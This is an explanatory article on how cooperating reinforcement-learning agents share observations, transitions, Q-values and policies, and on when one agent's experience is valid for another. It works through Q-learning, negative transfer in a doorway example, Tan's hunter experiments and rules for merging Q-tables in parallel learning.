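# How cooperating reinforcement-learning agents share experience, and what each method assumes

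## When one agent's experience is valid for another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot that the program controls) learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. This is slow because the agent has to try each action many times before the effects of chance average out. When several agents learn at once, they can try to speed this up by sharing raw observations, records of single steps, estimates of how good each action is, corrections to the parameters of a neural network, or whole rules of behaviour.

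Pooling experience can also do harm. One robot's record of what happened at a doorway helps a second robot only if the second would encounter much the same thing there, which may not be the case even if both robots are the same make and run the same program.

### Learning from single steps

The usual model of a lone learner is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) identifies stationarity as the model's key assumption, meaning that the transition and reward functions do not change over time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards weighted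 less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

One step of experience is a transition: a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns transitions into Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each transition the agent makes the update

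Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, or TD error: the gap between the old estimate and the reward plus discounted next value just observed. Suppose a robot values "forward" at 0.5, goes forward, gets no reward, and lands on a square whose best action it values at 1. With γ = 0.9 the new evidence points to 0.9, the TD error is 0.4, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.54.

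Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to the true optimal values. The proof requires a table with one entry per state and action, bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, and that every action be tried infinitely often in every state. A step need not begin in the state where the previous one ended. The proof treats each step as a card in a growing deck. To simulate action a in state s, one goes down from the top to a matching card, tosses a coin that lands heads with chance α, and replays the card on heads or continues down to the next match on tails. As the deck grows, the simulated world approaches the real one, provided the cards are unbiased samples of it. The argument doesn't depend on who collected the cards, so another agent's cards can go into the deck if they were produced by the same transition and reward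 probabilities.

The other agent's behavior also matters little, because Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about the best policy from data that another policy produced. Suppose the robot in the example lands on the new square and then tries an exploratory swerve that it values at only 0.2. Q-learning still uses the best value there, 1. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the value of the action the robot actually took next, so its estimate for "forward" falls from 0.5 to 0.468. An on-policy learner that uses another agent's transition is therefore learning partly from how that agent chooses actions, while one-step Q-learning takes only the reward and the next state.

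### Several agents in one environment

A Markov decision process has room for one learner. Any other agent counts as part of the environment and so has to behave in a fixed way, which Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called a "solipsistic view". The Markov game removes the restriction. Each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the next state and every agent's reward depend on what all of them do:

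P(s′, r | s, a, b)

Here a is the agent's action, r is its reward, and b is the other agents' combined actions. Littman's example is a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. A player who steps north with the ball keeps it if the square to the north is free. If the opponent is standing there, the move fails and the opponent gets the ball.

An agent that ignores the others does not see b. What it meets after its own action is an average over whatever they do:

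P_i(s′, r | s, a) = Σ_b π_others(b | s) · P(s′, r | s, a, b)

where π_others(b | s) is the chance that the other agents, following their present policies, choose b in state s. These are agent i's local dynamics. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, give the same formula for the next state alone. If the other agents keep to fixed policies, even random ones, the local dynamics are constant, agent i is back in an ordinary Markov decision process, and the convergence theorem applies.

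### The condition, and a doorway

At each state and action, Q-learning moves its estimate towards the average of r + γ max Q(s′, a′) over the data. When agent i learns from transitions that agent j collected, it needs this average under P_i, but the data give the average under P_j. Because the estimates of later states keep changing as agent i learns, the two averages can be relied on to match only if both agents have the same next-state probabilities and the same average reward. A transition from agent j is therefore sound data for agent i if P_i and P_j agree at that state and action.

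Take two robots of the same make in different parts of a building. Each has to pass a doorway that a neighbouring robot also uses. It can enter, which pays 1 if the neighbour gives way and 0 otherwise, or take a detour worth 0.6. Robot A's neighbour gives way 90% of the time and robot B's 20%, so entering is worth 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B. Learning alone, A comes to enter and B to take the detour, and both are right. If they pool their data in equal parts, both arrive at

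0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

for entering. Both then take the detour, and A gets 0.6 where it could have had 0.9, a loss of 0.3 on every pass. This is negative transfer: sharing has left the receiver worse off than learning alone. Other proportions do not help. Once A supplies more than about 57% of the data the pooled value rises above 0.6, both robots enter, and B loses 0.4. A single number cannot serve two robots that ought to act differently.

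Lazaric and Restelli (2011) proved a general version of this in *Transfer from Multiple MDPs*. A learner that fits Q-values to samples from several tasks is in effect estimating the Q-values of an average task, whose rewards and transition probabilities are the averages of the original tasks', weighted by each task's share of the data. Sources that are bad individually can therefore sometimes be good in combination. For example, Robot A could safely learn from equal amounts of data from two robots whose neighbours gave way 80% and 100% of the time, although neither rate matches its own.

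More data reduce the error due to chance but not the bias, and Lazaric and Restelli's error bound has a term for each. Which matters more depends on how much the agents differ. Suppose B's neighbour gave way 80% of the time. After n trials each, the mean squared error of A's estimate is 0.09/n from its own data and 0.0025 + 0.0625/n from the pooled data. The pooled estimate is at least as good up to 11 trials, and after that A would do better alone (though the pooled value tends to 0.85, which still leads A to enter). With the original figure of 20%, the pooled estimate is worse from the first trial. Slightly wrong experience therefore helps early on, but a method that never stops using it makes estimates less accurate later.

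### Identical agents with different partners

Homogeneous agents, those with the same observations, actions and form of reward, cannot always share experience. Albrecht and colleagues give an example, although they use it to make a point about policies. Two identical agents each see only their own position relative to two landmarks, and both receive a reward of 1 only when they have reached different landmarks. Suppose agent 1 has learned to go left and agent 2 to go right. Going left earns agent 1 the reward because agent 2 covers the right landmark, but it would earn agent 2 nothing because agent 1 is already on the left. The environment treats the two agents alike, but their partners behave differently. In a symmetric two-agent game, the local dynamics are guaranteed to be the same for both agents when they follow the same policy, but here the best joint policy requires them to follow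 different ones.

An agent's position in a network can also make its experience misleading for another agent. *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems* (Garant, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that either carry out tasks or forward them to neighbours. One agent receives a large number of tasks from outside the network and may have to pass them on. Another receives tasks from a neighbour and may have to steer them away from a second neighbour that is already overloaded. An accurate record from one of these agents that a forwarded task was soon done would mislead the other. Garant and colleagues regard experience as interchangeable between two other agents in the network, which have similar traffic with their neighbours.

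Littman's soccer experiments suggest how much the other agent can matter. A player trained by Q-learning against a random opponent won 99.4% of its completed games against a random opponent and 26.1% against a hand-written one. A player trained with the same algorithm against another learner won 76.3% against the hand-written opponent. The rules and board were the same throughout. The comparison is rough, since Littman attributed the better player's result partly to luck, and it concerns finished policies rather than shared data.

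### Partners that learn

An agent's local dynamics depend on the other agents' policies, so they change whenever those agents learn, a problem called non-stationarity. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates it with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors. The first player then reacts, and each player's record of what works goes out of date.

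An agent's own past data is then subject to the same condition as another agent's data. Suppose robot A's neighbour learns to push through and now gives way only half the time. Entering is now worth 0.5, so the detour is better. But if half of A's stored transitions date from before the change, A estimates the value of entering at 0.7 and keeps going in. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a serious obstacle for deep reinforcement learning, which relies on a replay memory, a store of old transitions that the agent samples repeatedly. An agent without such a store can keep up with slow changes in its partners, because each update reduces the weight of earlier ones. An agent with a large store keeps learning from transitions that no longer reflect how its partners behave. Foerster and colleagues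 also note that, in principle, the Q-values would be stationary again if they depended on the other agents' policies as well as on the state. Similarly, the robots' data from the doorway would not have conflicted if they had recorded what sort of neighbour stood there.

Independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment, often works well even though it has no general guarantee of convergence. Albrecht and colleagues tested it on an 11 by 11 grid where two agents collect two items, one of which they must collect together. Over 50 training runs, it learned faster than a central learner that chose both agents' actions, because each agent had 6 actions to explore while the central learner had 36 combinations. Both methods reached the optimal behaviour. But success within a team does not make the team's experience valid outside it. In a case study in *Remembering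 the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), agents that had adapted to one another settled on conventions that failed with partners that did not adapt.

### What agents can pass on

Following earlier work on simulated hunters, *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Nunes and Oliveira, 2002) divides what agents can share into states of the environment, episodes, and internal parameters and policies. The list has since grown slightly, and the validity condition applies differently to each item.

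An observation shows where things are now, not what an action will do, so agents in the same environment can share observations even if their local dynamics differ, as long as the receiver can fit them into its own view. A transition is one sample from the sender's local dynamics, so the two agents' dynamics need to match only at that state and action.

Sharing Q-values requires a closer match between agents than sharing transitions does. If a corridor leads to each robot's doorway, a step along it has the same result for A and B, so they can exchange transitions from it. But with γ = 0.9, the step has a Q-value of 0.81 for A, which will go through the door, and 0.54 for B, which will take the detour. A Q-value depends on everything that happens afterward, so a mismatch in one place affects the Q-values in all the states that lead there.

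Gradients are the corrections an agent computes for its neural network's parameters. They depend on the lender's data and current parameters, so the receiver needs a network of the same shape with parameters close to the lender's. A policy can be valid for the receiver even when the lender's Q-values are not. If B's neighbour gave way 70% of the time, the Q-value of entering would be 0.7 for B and 0.9 for A, but entering would still be the right action for both.

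### Differences in where agents have been

Two agents can face the same local dynamics and still collect very different data, because they differ in how often they visit each state (their state distributions). Suppose one robot works in the north wing of a building and another in the south wing, with the same rules in both. The second robot's transitions show what would happen to the first if it went to the south wing. This difference helps tabular Q-learning, because the convergence theorem requires experience of every state and action, in any order. However, Nunes and Oliveira warn that agents that exchange too much may all end up following the same path, which wastes the exploration that several agents make possible.

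Experience from one task can be invalid for another even when both tasks' states and actions come from the same distribution. *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning* (Tirinzoni, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) assumes such a common distribution across all tasks. Naive pooling still gives a biased answer, even with unlimited data, because the rewards and next states come from different tasks. The paper's method handles rewards and next states separately, so it can transfer next states from a task that has different rewards but the same transitions.

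State distributions do matter in some settings. On-policy methods average over the states that the learner's own policy visits, so data from another policy must be corrected with importance weights, which weight each transition by how likely the learner was to produce it, relative to the policy that did. A neural network that cannot fit every state exactly will be most accurate where the data are densest, which may not be where the receiver needs accuracy. And if agents see only part of the state, a difference in state distributions can also make their dynamics look different. A robot that works at rush hour and one that works at night may both record "at the doorway, nobody in sight", with very different results. The dynamics each robot observes are an average over hidden situations, and how often each situation occurs depends on when and where the robot was working.

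### Three assumptions

Methods for sharing experience seldom test the validity condition directly. Instead, they assume something that would make it hold, at least approximately. Garant and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that different methods make different assumptions, three of which recur.

One assumption is that the agents do not interact. Each has its own copy of the same task, which no other agent can affect. The sum over other agents' actions then drops out of the formula, and P_i and P_j are the same function however much the agents learn. Garant and colleagues attribute this assumption to Kretchmar's exchange of Q-values and to the asynchronous sharing of gradients by Mnih and colleagues. It is the simplest of the three assumptions, but it excludes most situations in which agents work together.

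Another requirement is a known mapping between tasks. If one robot's actions are "left" and "right" and another's are "north" and "south", we cannot compare their dynamics until we know which states and actions correspond. An inter-task mapping matches states and actions in a source task, where the knowledge comes from, to those in a target task, where an agent reuses it. For homogeneous agents, the mapping is usually trivial. A correct mapping makes the comparison possible but does not guarantee that the dynamics agree, as with robots A and B, whose dynamics differed despite a perfect mapping.

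The last assumption is that the agents' local dynamics are alike, and that their values are therefore alike too. Watkins and Dayan's proof shows that if two processes have nearly the same transition probabilities and rewards, the values of the same actions in both are close, with a gap that grows at most with the square of the number of steps. Similar values do not imply similar dynamics, however. Two doors may each be worth 0.9 although one leads to the loading bay and the other to the charging point, so a Q-value carries over from one door to the other but a record of where the door leads does not. Some methods assume only that values are similar. One is Taylor's method for transfer between tasks that agents learn in parallel. Garant and colleagues object that values may differ when agents work under different transition dynamics.

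Agents may interact and still have similar local dynamics, as the two well-matched agents in the task network do. An assumption can also hold in one part of an environment and fail in another. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Interactions by Negotiation and Knowledge Transfer*, study warehouse robots that affect one another only when they come close, such as at a crossing. Each robot first learns the task alone. Later, working among others, it compares the immediate reward for each action with the reward it learned to expect. If the two differ, it treats that state and action as requiring coordination. This comparison takes little computation and tests whether experience gathered alone still holds, but it covers only immediate rewards. It would miss a neighbour that changes where the robot ends up without changing the reward for that step.

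## Hunters that share observations, episodes and policies

The first studies of shared experience examined how much time a group of learners could save. Whitehead (1991) analyzed the question theoretically in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, Ming Tan (1993) compared communicating Q-learning agents with an equal number of independent ones, by Tan's account the first such comparison. The agents were hunters chasing prey around a grid. The communicating hunters shared what they saw, records of successful hunts, or their whole tables of Q-values.

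### The most that watching can save

Whitehead considered tasks in which the only reward comes at a goal. An agent whose Q-values all start at zero has nothing to guide it, so it moves at random until it first reaches the goal. If its random moves lead away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space (the greatest distance from any state to the goal). When 55% of the moves that change the agent's distance from the goal lead away from it, ten extra steps of depth multiply the expected search time by about seven.

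In what Whitehead called learning by watching, each agent also updates its Q-values from every state, action and reward it observes in the other agents, as if the experience were its own. The expected time to learn the actions along an optimal path then falls towards the minimum possible at a rate of O(1/n), where n is the number of agents, so doubling the number of agents roughly halves the excess over that minimum.

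The proof assumes that actions are deterministic, that the state space has the same regular structure all around the goal, and that every agent correctly observes the states, actions and rewards of all the others. Even then, a group of beginners may need exponential time. With the 55% figure, it would take about seven agents to offset ten extra steps of depth. A skilled role model helps far more. A beginner that watches an expert solve the same task, and starts again whenever it has gone too long without success, can learn the optimal path in a time that does not depend on the size of the state space.

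### The hunting task

Tan's prey move at random. At each time step a hunter moves up, down, left or right, and several agents may occupy the same cell. In the first two studies, a hunter captures a prey when they are in the same cell. The hunter receives a reward for each capture and a penalty for each move that doesn't result in a capture.

A hunter sees only the cells within a certain distance, its visual depth. Its state is the position of the nearest prey relative to itself, so (−2, 2) means the prey is in the lower left corner of a field of depth 2. When no prey is in sight, the hunter records a single default state. A field of depth d therefore gives (2d + 1)² + 1 states, or 26 at depth 2, each with four Q-values. Tables this small are still useful because researchers can inspect every learned value, a reason *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*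 (2026) gives for using them in predator-prey worlds.

The hunters use one-step Q-learning and choose actions by the Boltzmann distribution:

p(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)/T)

The temperature T sets how random the choice is. A hunter with only two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.6, would choose the better one 88% of the time at T = 0.1 and 55% at T = 1.

Each trial ended with the first capture. Tan then moved the successful hunter to a random cell and left the other agents where they were. Tan measured performance as the average number of steps per trial, first during training and then, once performance had settled, in tests where the hunters always took the action with the highest Q-value.

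### Scouts

The first study added a scout to a task with one hunter and one prey. The scout moved at random and could not capture the prey. At every step it sent the hunter its action and what it saw. The hunter knew where the scout had started, so it could track the scout's position and work out where the prey was relative to its own. The hunter used its own sighting of the prey if it had one and the scout's otherwise.

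The hunter needed fewer steps with a scout than without one, and the advantage grew with the scout's visual depth, although one of the three differences in training was not statistically significant. The scout's reports gave the hunter more states to learn about, because prey could appear well outside the hunter's own visual field, but the benefit of the extra information outweighed this drawback.

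Whether two hunters benefited from scouting for each other depended on how far they could see. At the shortest visual depth, mutual scouts did worse than independent hunters in training and no better in tests. At the middle depth they did equally well in training and better in tests, and at the greatest depth they did better in both. According to Tan, a short-sighted scout could not stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. The scout's reports were accurate, and its partner could translate them into its own view, but they stopped too soon to be useful. Accurate observations can therefore slow learning if they enlarge the table without giving the agent enough practice in the new states.

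### One policy, averaged policies and replayed episodes

In the second study, two hunters chased one prey without sharing what they saw. Tan tested three ways they could share what they had learned or done.

The simplest method was a common policy, stored in a single Q-table that one hunter kept. At each step, the other hunter sent its sensation to the first, received an action, and reported the reward. The shared table therefore received two updates per time step, compared with one for an independent hunter's table.

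With policy averaging, each hunter kept its own table, and every 10, 50 or 200 steps both hunters replaced each entry with the mean of the two:

Q(s, a) ← ½ [ Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) ]

Hunters at all three intervals learned faster than independent ones. The best interval depended on the visual depth.

When only one hunter has visited a state, averaging dilutes what it learned there, whereas a common table preserves it. Suppose the first hunter has learned values of 0.8 and 0.6 for two actions in some state, and the second has never been there and still has zeros. Averaging gives 0.4 and 0.3. The better action still ranks first, but the gap has halved, so at T = 0.1 the hunters choose it only 73% of the time. Cunningham and Cao, in *Non-Reciprocating Sharing Methods in Cooperative Q-Learning Environments*, use a common table as the upper bound on what sharing can achieve. They also describe a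 merging rule that avoids the dilution by taking each entry from the agent that has tried that action in that state most often. Where both hunters have plenty of experience, however, averaging reduces the effect of chance on their estimates.

The third way was to share episodes. A hunter that captured a prey sent its partner the whole sequence of sensations, actions and rewards that had led to the capture. The partner replayed the sequence from beginning to end to update its own table. If the table starts at zero and the hunt took five moves, the first replay credits only the fifth move with the capture, and the fourth gains credit only when the hunter goes through those states again. Replaying the episode backwards would have carried some of the reward to the first move in a single pass.

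Tan also had two beginners learn from the episodes of an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey. Q-learning can use such episodes because it is off-policy.

All the sharing hunters learned faster than the independent ones, and those with an expert learned fastest. These early differences were statistically significant. Among the methods for sharing between peers, there was no conclusive evidence that any was better than the others. All the hunters eventually reached the same level of performance, including those that learned alone. (The published curves, which cover 500 trials, show cumulative averages, so a fast start remains visible in them after the hunters have become equally good.)

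This result is expected if a partner's experience is just more of the same data. Each hunter could eventually gather all the experience it needed alone, but sharing provided it sooner. The comparison is also between hunters with the same number of trials, so those that shared had more data to learn from.

Later results for merging Q-tables were weaker. In *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning*, Ahmadabadi and Asadpour (2002) used their own version of the task, with three hunters in a 10 by 10 world. When the hunters had equal amounts of experience, merging their tables sometimes helped slightly against a randomly moving prey. Against a prey that fled, merging made almost no difference or did slight harm. These results do not directly contradict Tan's, because the hunters in the later study also controlled their speed and direction, and they merged their tables only after every 50 trials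 in total, or about 17 per hunter.

Blackmore's *Co-operative Q-Learning* describes an experiment in which robots that averaged their Q-values in a maze did significantly worse than robots that learned alone. Part of the reason may be that averaging diluted what each robot had learned, since the maze had three sections and each robot mostly stayed in its own. Ahmadabadi and Asadpour similarly object that plain averaging gives every agent's table the same weight, regardless of how much that agent has learned.

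### What the messages cost

Tan gave upper bounds on the average amount each hunter has to communicate per time step. In the table, N is the number of hunters.

| What the hunters share | Upper bound per hunter per step |
|---|---|
| Sensations | The bits for one sensation and one action |
| A common policy | The bits for one sensation, one action and one reward |
| Policies, by averaging | (N − 1) × P × F |
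| Episodes | (N − 1) × E |

E is the number of bits needed to store one sensation, action and reward, and F is how often the hunters exchange policies. P is the size of a policy, which is the number of states times the number of actions times the bits needed to store one sensation, action and Q-value.

At a visual depth of 2, the Q-table has 26 × 4 = 104 entries. If two hunters average their tables every 10 steps, each sends about ten entries per step; if they average every 200 steps, each sends about half an entry per step. Sharing an episode takes at most one record per step. Averaging can therefore require the most communication of any method or the least, depending on the interval, and the amount grows with the table. The upper bounds for sharing episodes and for using a common policy are the same with two hunters, but with ten hunters the bound for episodes is nine times as high, because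 each hunter sends its episodes to nine others.

Hunters with a common policy cannot move until the policy-keeper replies, a drawback that the bounds leave out. Hunters with their own tables can keep acting when communication fails. Tan also suggested that such a hunter might adopt its partner's decision only when it lacked confidence in its own.

### Prey that needs two hunters

In the third study, a capture required both hunters to be in the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters learned to head straight for a prey. This worked if they chose the same one. Otherwise, both received the penalty for every move. Their performance kept fluctuating and did not improve much.

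An independent hunter has a single Q-value for approaching a prey in a given position, whether its partner is close by or on the far side of the grid. Tan added the partner's relative position to the state so that hunters could tell these situations apart, but this made the Q-table much larger. At a visual depth of 2, a hunter that can see both a prey and a partner has up to 26² = 676 states instead of 26. These hunters, which observed each other but sent no messages, started slowly, then overtook the independent hunters and settled at far fewer steps per capture. Hunters that also sent each other their sensations and locations had still more states to learn and started even more slowly, but they eventually performed best.

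The same approach helped when there was only one prey and the hunters could not choose different targets. Tan took this as a sign that hunters aware of their partners had learned herding patterns, but did not analyse their movements. The evidence in this study is also weaker than in the second, because the published curves show typical runs of up to 10,000 trials rather than averages over many runs.

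Changing what the hunters could perceive improved their final performance. More experience of the kind they already had would not have been enough, because an independent hunter's table did not include its partner's position.

### What the hunters had in common

Averaging Q-tables requires homogeneous hunters, because each entry must refer to the same situation and action in both tables. Tan argued that sharing episodes requires less similarity, since any hunter that can interpret an episode can use it, even if its visual depth is different. For example, a short-sighted hunter could read a distant sighting in its partner's episode as "no prey in sight". The experiment with the expert supports only part of this claim, because the expert differed from the beginners in how it chose actions, and Tan did not report a test in which hunters with different visual depths exchanged episodes.

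The hunters in the second study also had almost no effect on each other. Each could capture the prey alone, they could not block each other's way, and the prey moved at random whatever they did. After a capture, only the successful hunter moved to a new place, so the prey was still there for the other hunter. Their local dynamics were therefore nearly the same throughout, so one hunter's transitions were valid data for the other. In the third study, where the hunters depended on each other, they shared only sensations and locations. Tan never tested whether policies or episodes are worth sharing between agents that affect one another.

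Berenji and Vengerov, in *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared agents that share a policy with agents that learn independently. The agents cross a grid to reach "opportunities", which carry different rewards, expire after a while, and disappear as soon as one agent reaches them. An agent's score is its average reward per step, minus a penalty for travel. On a 20 by 40 grid, two independent agents scored 3.23 after 200 steps of learning, and two that shared one set of Q-values scored 1.61. When Berenji and Vengerov gave each agent its own half of the grid, independent agents scored 5.48 and sharing agents scored 6.24.

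Berenji and Vengerov suggest that agents with the same Q-values prefer the same opportunities and so interfere with each other. On this account, the agents do worse because they become too similar, even if each one's data are accurate. The two agents that had to reach different landmarks faced the same problem.

In another experiment with higher travel costs, three agents worked in each of two parallel worlds, and each agent shared its Q-values only with its counterpart in the other world. They scored 3.99 after 200 steps, compared with 3.52 for independent agents that had learned for twice as long. Three agents that shared Q-values within one world scored −0.48. Both groups used the same sharing method, but counterparts in separate worlds never competed for the same opportunity.

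## Periodic exchange of Q-values between copies of one task

Berenji and Vengerov's agents did better when they shared Q-values only with counterparts in a separate world. Parallel reinforcement learning goes further and gives every agent its own simulation of the same single-agent task. The agents learn separately and periodically combine their Q-values. The purpose is to solve one task sooner by using several processors, so the agents never have to work together.

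Kretchmar proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Parallel Reinforcement Learning* (2002), described here as reported in Grounds's doctoral thesis, *Scaling-Up Reinforcement Learning using Parallelization and Symbolic Planning* (2007). Kretchmar worked on bandit problems, which have a single state and several actions with uncertain rewards, like a row of slot machines. For each action, an agent stores an estimate of the reward and the number of times it has tried the action. After every agent has acted once, the agents average their estimates, weighting each by its number of trials. The synchronisation period, the number of learning steps between two exchanges, is one. Kretchmar's simulations showed excellent speed-ups but did not include communication overhead, and proofs that averaging Q-values saves time came later.

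### Counting the same trials twice

If agent i has tried an action nᵢ times and estimates its value at Qᵢ, the merged estimate is

Q = Σᵢ nᵢ Qᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ

Suppose one agent has tried an action 10 times with a mean reward of 0.6, and another has tried it 30 times with a mean of 0.4. Their rewards add up to 6 + 12 = 18 over 40 trials, so the merged estimate is 0.45. A plain average of the two means would give 0.5 because it gives the 10 trials the same total weight as the 30.

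Both agents now adopt 0.45. If each stores a count of 40 with it, both counts refer to the same 40 trials. Merging again before either agent acts then leaves the estimate at 0.45 but raises the count to 80, and a third merge raises it to 160.

The inflated count distorts the estimate once the agents gather new evidence. Suppose that after the first merge each agent tries the action 20 more times, with a mean reward of 0.6. The true average over all 80 trials is (18 + 24)/80 = 0.525. If each agent stored a count of 40 after the first merge, it now has a count of 60 and an estimate of 0.5, and the next merge gives 0.5 with a combined count of 120. If the agents had first merged ten more times without acting, each would have had a count of 40,960, and the new trials would have moved its estimate only from 0.45 to about 0.4501.

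Private counts avoid this. Each agent adopts the merged estimate but keeps the count of its own trials, here 10 and 30. The agents can then merge as often as they like and still get 0.45 from 40 trials. After the 20 new trials each, the first agent has an estimate of 0.55 from 30 trials and the second 0.51 from 50. Merging gives

(30 × 0.55 + 50 × 0.51)/80 = 0.525

which is correct. The method works because replacing each estimate with the weighted average leaves the total Σ nᵢ Qᵢ unchanged. It has a side effect between merges: the first agent treats the 0.45 as if it rested on only 10 trials, so its estimate jumps to 0.55 when the evidence available to it supports 0.5. The next merge corrects this. Kretchmar's scheme appears to use private counts, since Grounds describes the weight as the number of times the agent itself has tried the action.

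### Merging in tasks with many states

In a bandit problem, each estimate is a mean of rewards, so the number of trials is the right weight for combining estimates. In a longer task, the count is only a rough guide to how good an estimate is, because each update also uses the Q-value of the next state, which may still be wrong. A fixed learning rate also makes the count less reliable, because it gives recent updates more influence than old ones. With α = 0.1, the starting value still has a weight of 35% in the Q-value after 10 updates, and 4% after 30.

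Grounds compared four merging rules in such tasks. The agents used Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that also passes each TD error back to recently visited states and actions. They represented their Q-values with tile coding, which lays one or more grids over the state space and gives each cell a weight for each action. The Q-value of an action is the sum of its weights in the cells that contain the current state. At each exchange, the agents merged their weights, and all continued from the merged weights.

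One of the tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must reverse up one side of a valley to gather enough speed to climb the other. Groups of up to eight simulated agents merged their weights every 250 steps. When they started with values that were too high and kept the lowest value of each weight, they learned faster at first. Their performance then deteriorated, more quickly in larger groups. A random exploratory move could make a good action look bad, and the low value persisted unless every agent raised it before the next merge. Starting with low values and keeping the highest gave a larger early gain but then failed because of overestimates. Learning was stable but slow when the agents averaged their weights, because averaging diluted each agent's discoveries.

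Weighting by visits gave the best results in every task Grounds tried. Each agent counted how often it had used each weight since the last merge, and reset the counts after merging. Suppose two agents start from a merged weight of 0.45, and one raises it to 0.6 while the other never uses it. The mean of their weights is 0.525, but the visit-weighted average is 0.6. Resetting the counts prevents old visits from being counted twice, but it also discards the record of how much evidence supported the 0.45. A few unlucky visits by one agent can therefore replace a value learned by the whole group.

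Merging could also make the final policy slightly worse. In longer Mountain Car runs, where exploration and the learning rate declined to zero, groups of four and eight agents settled near 125 steps per episode, while a single agent or a pair came close to 120. Grounds suggests that averaging damped the large late changes that would have moved the agents out of a slightly inferior solution.

Part of the benefit may come from having several attempts at the task. To test this, Grounds let agents learn without communicating and kept the best one from each run. In Mountain Car, picking the best agent worked almost as well as visit-weighted merging. In a large grid world with walls and "sticky" areas, where moves often fail, it gave only small speed-ups, while merging gave large ones. Agents that merge can divide up the work of ruling out places where the goal might be.

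### Best value, average or expertness

*Bat Q-Learning Algorithm* (Abed-alguni, 2017) describes several other ways to combine Q-tables. In BEST-Q, all agents copy the Q-value for each state-action pair from the agent with the highest total reward for that pair, with recent rewards counting more. In AVE-Q, each agent averages its own Q-value with that best one. Expertness weighting, which Ahmadabadi and Asadpour introduced as weighted strategy sharing, averages the agents' tables, weighting each by that agent's share of the group's expertness. An agent's expertness can be measured, for example, by the total reward it has collected.

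The two agents from the bandit example would end up with the following estimates. The BEST-Q and AVE-Q figures assume a discount factor of 0.9 and steady rewards.

| Rule | Agent with 10 trials, mean 0.6 | Agent with 30 trials, mean 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by trials | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| BEST-Q | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AVE-Q | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by total reward | 0.47 | 0.47 |

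If both agents face the same slot machine, the difference between 0.6 and 0.4 is due to chance, and 0.45 is the best estimate. BEST-Q instead adopts the luckier agent's 0.6. This is less of a problem in deterministic tasks, the only kind that Abed-alguni considers, because the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Abed-alguni also objects that BEST-Q removes the group's diversity by leaving every agent with the same table, that AVE-Q preserves some diversity but keeps bad values in the mixture, and that a few extreme values can distort an expertness-weighted average. A fourth rule, PSO-Q, moves each of an agent's Q-values by partly random amounts towards the best value that the agent has found itself and the best that any agent has found. Finding suitable settings for PSO-Q usually takes several trial simulations.

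Expertness weighting also needs to account for where each agent is expert. According to Blackmore, in the three-section maze where averaging had made robots slower, weighting by each robot's expertness in the whole maze also made them slightly slower. Measuring expertness separately for each section, or for each state, cut the average number of steps to the goal by more than half. A robot that knows only the north of a building should get a large weight for the north and almost none for the south, but a single score gives it the same weight everywhere.

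Q-values that are good individually may be inconsistent when combined. In Blackmore's simulations, tables assembled from several agents' values often contained loops, where taking the highest-valued action in each state led the agent back to where it started. Agents that stopped learning after the merge got stuck in these loops, while those that kept learning escaped because each circuit lowered the Q-values along it.

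*A Comparison Study of Cooperative Q-learning Algorithms for Independent Learners* (Abed-Alguni, Paul and colleagues, 2016) tested BEST-Q, AVE-Q, PSO-Q, expertness weighting and a combination of the four on shortest-path problems and a taxi task. When the learners had equal experience, sharing Q-values gave about the same results as a single agent learning alone. When their experience differed, most of the methods did better than a single agent and performed about equally well.

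Grounds's agents, however, gained from merging even though they had all taken the same number of steps. One likely reason is that agents with equal total experience can have very unequal experience of a particular state, and merging by visit counts makes use of that difference. Another is that pooling reduces the effect of chance, which matters in a grid world where moves fail at random but not in a deterministic task.

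### How often to exchange

Abed-Alguni and colleagues found that agents with unequal experience gained most when they shared very often. Blackmore, by contrast, found that after a first exchange, sharing at regular intervals brought no further improvement, and explained that the first exchange had already made the agents about equally expert. Further exchanges help only if the agents learn different things in between.

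Grounds measured both the benefit and the overhead of frequent exchange. With two simulated agents in the easier version of the grid world, and communication overhead ignored, shorter synchronisation periods sped up learning until each agent needed about half as many steps as a single agent learning alone. This is a linear speed-up, where n agents take 1/n of the time. Periods of 100 and 1,000 steps both came close to this limit, so exchanging more often than every 1,000 steps brought little further benefit.

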